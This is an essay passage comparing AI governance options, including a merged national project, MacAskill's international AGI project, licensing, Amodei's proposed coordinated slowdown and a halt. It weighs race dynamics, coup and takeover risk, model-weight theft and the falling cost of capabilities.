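Merging the projects would also remove the competition that improves safety. Companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products where customers can tell the difference. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei leads Anthropic, which benefits from this account. Such competition also works best on practices that recruits and customers can see.

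Pooling Western chips might speed up American development and lengthen the US lead over China, which would let the US go more slowly later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Pausing would also be politically harder for a project meant to beat China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a national race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, in which case an American crash programme could provoke it into doing so.

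A permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, so it belongs in the total. If merging five projects cut the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 4% but added a 2% chance of a permanent coup, the merger would do more harm than good. If it cut the chance of takeover from 75% to 53%, as in Gan's step from three labs to two, the same 2% would hardly matter. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misaligned AI below 10% and accept that people with higher estimates have more reason to favour a merger.

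### Three targets or one

The best argument for merging that doesn't depend on racing is that it leaves fewer projects to steal from. If each of three projects independently had a 10% chance of losing its model weights, the chance that at least one lost them would be 27%. Together, the three would match a single project's 10% risk only if each cut its own to about 3.5%. A theft would also add another developer, who would probably not be careful.

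A single project might also be better protected, because it could draw on government security agencies and a bigger budget. But it would be a more valuable target, and Davidson and Hadshar expect it to attract stronger attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it was much larger than the projects it replaced, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than all of them combined. Davidson and Hadshar add that the government could provide or require strong security for several companies, and conclude that a merger would make theft harder but also more tempting. A merger would probably do more to stop criminals and small states than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying.

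### Comparing the options

The proposals differ in which effects of an extra project they address.

| Option | Number of runs | Pressure to hurry | Reckless or mistaken projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Ends duplicate runs at home | Ends the race at home, may sharpen the one abroad | Leaves one at home, with no rival to notice its mistakes |
| International project | Restricts large runs outside it | Mostly ends it among members | Leaves one, with several governments watching it |
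| A few licensed developers | Limits them only if licences do | Limits it only if licences control speed | Addresses them directly |
| Coordinated slowdown | Spreads them out, may not cancel any | Addresses it directly | Helps if inspectors check everyone |
| Halt | Stops them while it lasts | Removes it if everyone trusts the halt | Stops only those who comply |

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The stated purpose was to race, so a national programme like this would shift the pressure to hurry from companies to countries. It would reduce the number of reckless projects in the US only if the government also closed the private ones.

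Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and other countries, including China, could join. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the project's approval.

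The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the computing power would be in the US and half in the other founding countries. Every founder's leaders would have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres. This arrangement would address the fear of a coup better than a national project would, because each government would have a reason to stop the others from taking over.

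MacAskill tentatively prefers this plan to the alternatives but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. Countries outside the project could also keep racing against it, although the plan offers them a share of the profits for not doing so.

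Davidson and Hadshar mention a middle course, in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Amodei's June 2026 plan is close to this. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), the plan would require outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power. The government could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that sped up the other three. In November, Amodei extended the idea to training and internal use. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects that arguments over individual decisions will be unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is so immature.

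Licensing is the most direct way to exclude a reckless developer. By itself, it does little to limit the number of runs, since ten licensed companies could each release a model every month. Requiring a separate licence for each dangerous run would solve that problem. Licensed companies would also keep racing one another unless the rules limited their speed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a coordinated slowdown in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The extra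 time would help less if every run carried its own risk regardless of timing.

Some coordination between competitors may break antitrust law, and Amodei says it would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Gan thinks regulators could treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices, but does not show that an exemption would be harmless. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A government could answer this objection by setting the pace itself.

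Anthropic has tried slowing down alone. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it kept this up throughout the transition to much more capable AI, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

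Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the US resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he believes safe AI is possible.

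A halt would stop new runs by everyone who complied, for as long as it lasted. It would not remove the danger from models already in use, and anyone who cheated would gain more than under a slowdown because the others would have stopped completely. Its value afterwards would depend on how people used the time. If they learned nothing about safety, the 25 runs would carry the same risk as before.

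Gan's results suggest that a rule on speed matters more than the exact number of projects. Davidson and Hadshar think that whether there is one project or several matters less than how well a government designs and runs the arrangement. Together these make a reasonable case for a few licensed developers, with limits on both their speed and their dangerous runs. This would address all three effects without giving one organisation all the power, though it would rely heavily on competent regulators, as would a single project.

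### When more developers can do it

Training frontier models is becoming more expensive, which may force some companies out. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one, because a second project can still pay for itself if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. However, building a model of some *fixed* capability becomes cheaper as algorithms and chips improve. If a model is dangerous, the number of organisations able to build one like it will therefore tend to grow, and any limit on the number of projects has to account for this.

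Suppose the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10^27 operations today would need about 10^26 in two years and 10^25 in four, far below the threshold in MacAskill's treaty. The treaty lets the international project change the threshold as algorithms improve, but every reduction would bring more companies and universities under supervision, including many whose models were harmless.

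The same trend weakens any policy that relies on a few careful leaders. If five developers could build a dangerous model today and the number doubled every year, there would be 80 in four years. If each had an independent 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that all 80 were careful would be about one in 4,600. Leads are also short. Amodei writes, in the passage about Anthropic's delay, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

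Publishing research would spread capabilities faster, even though it might slow the race. In Gan's model, labs that immediately shared every capability discovery would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also receive the discoveries, and smaller developers, who could use them to catch up.

Restricting the supply of chips and protecting model weights better could slow the spread, but neither would stop algorithms from improving. If the limit on projects is temporary, people have to use the time to make the older dangers survivable. For example, if the world could quickly detect and contain any new pathogen, it would be less dangerous for the eightieth developer to build a model able to design one.
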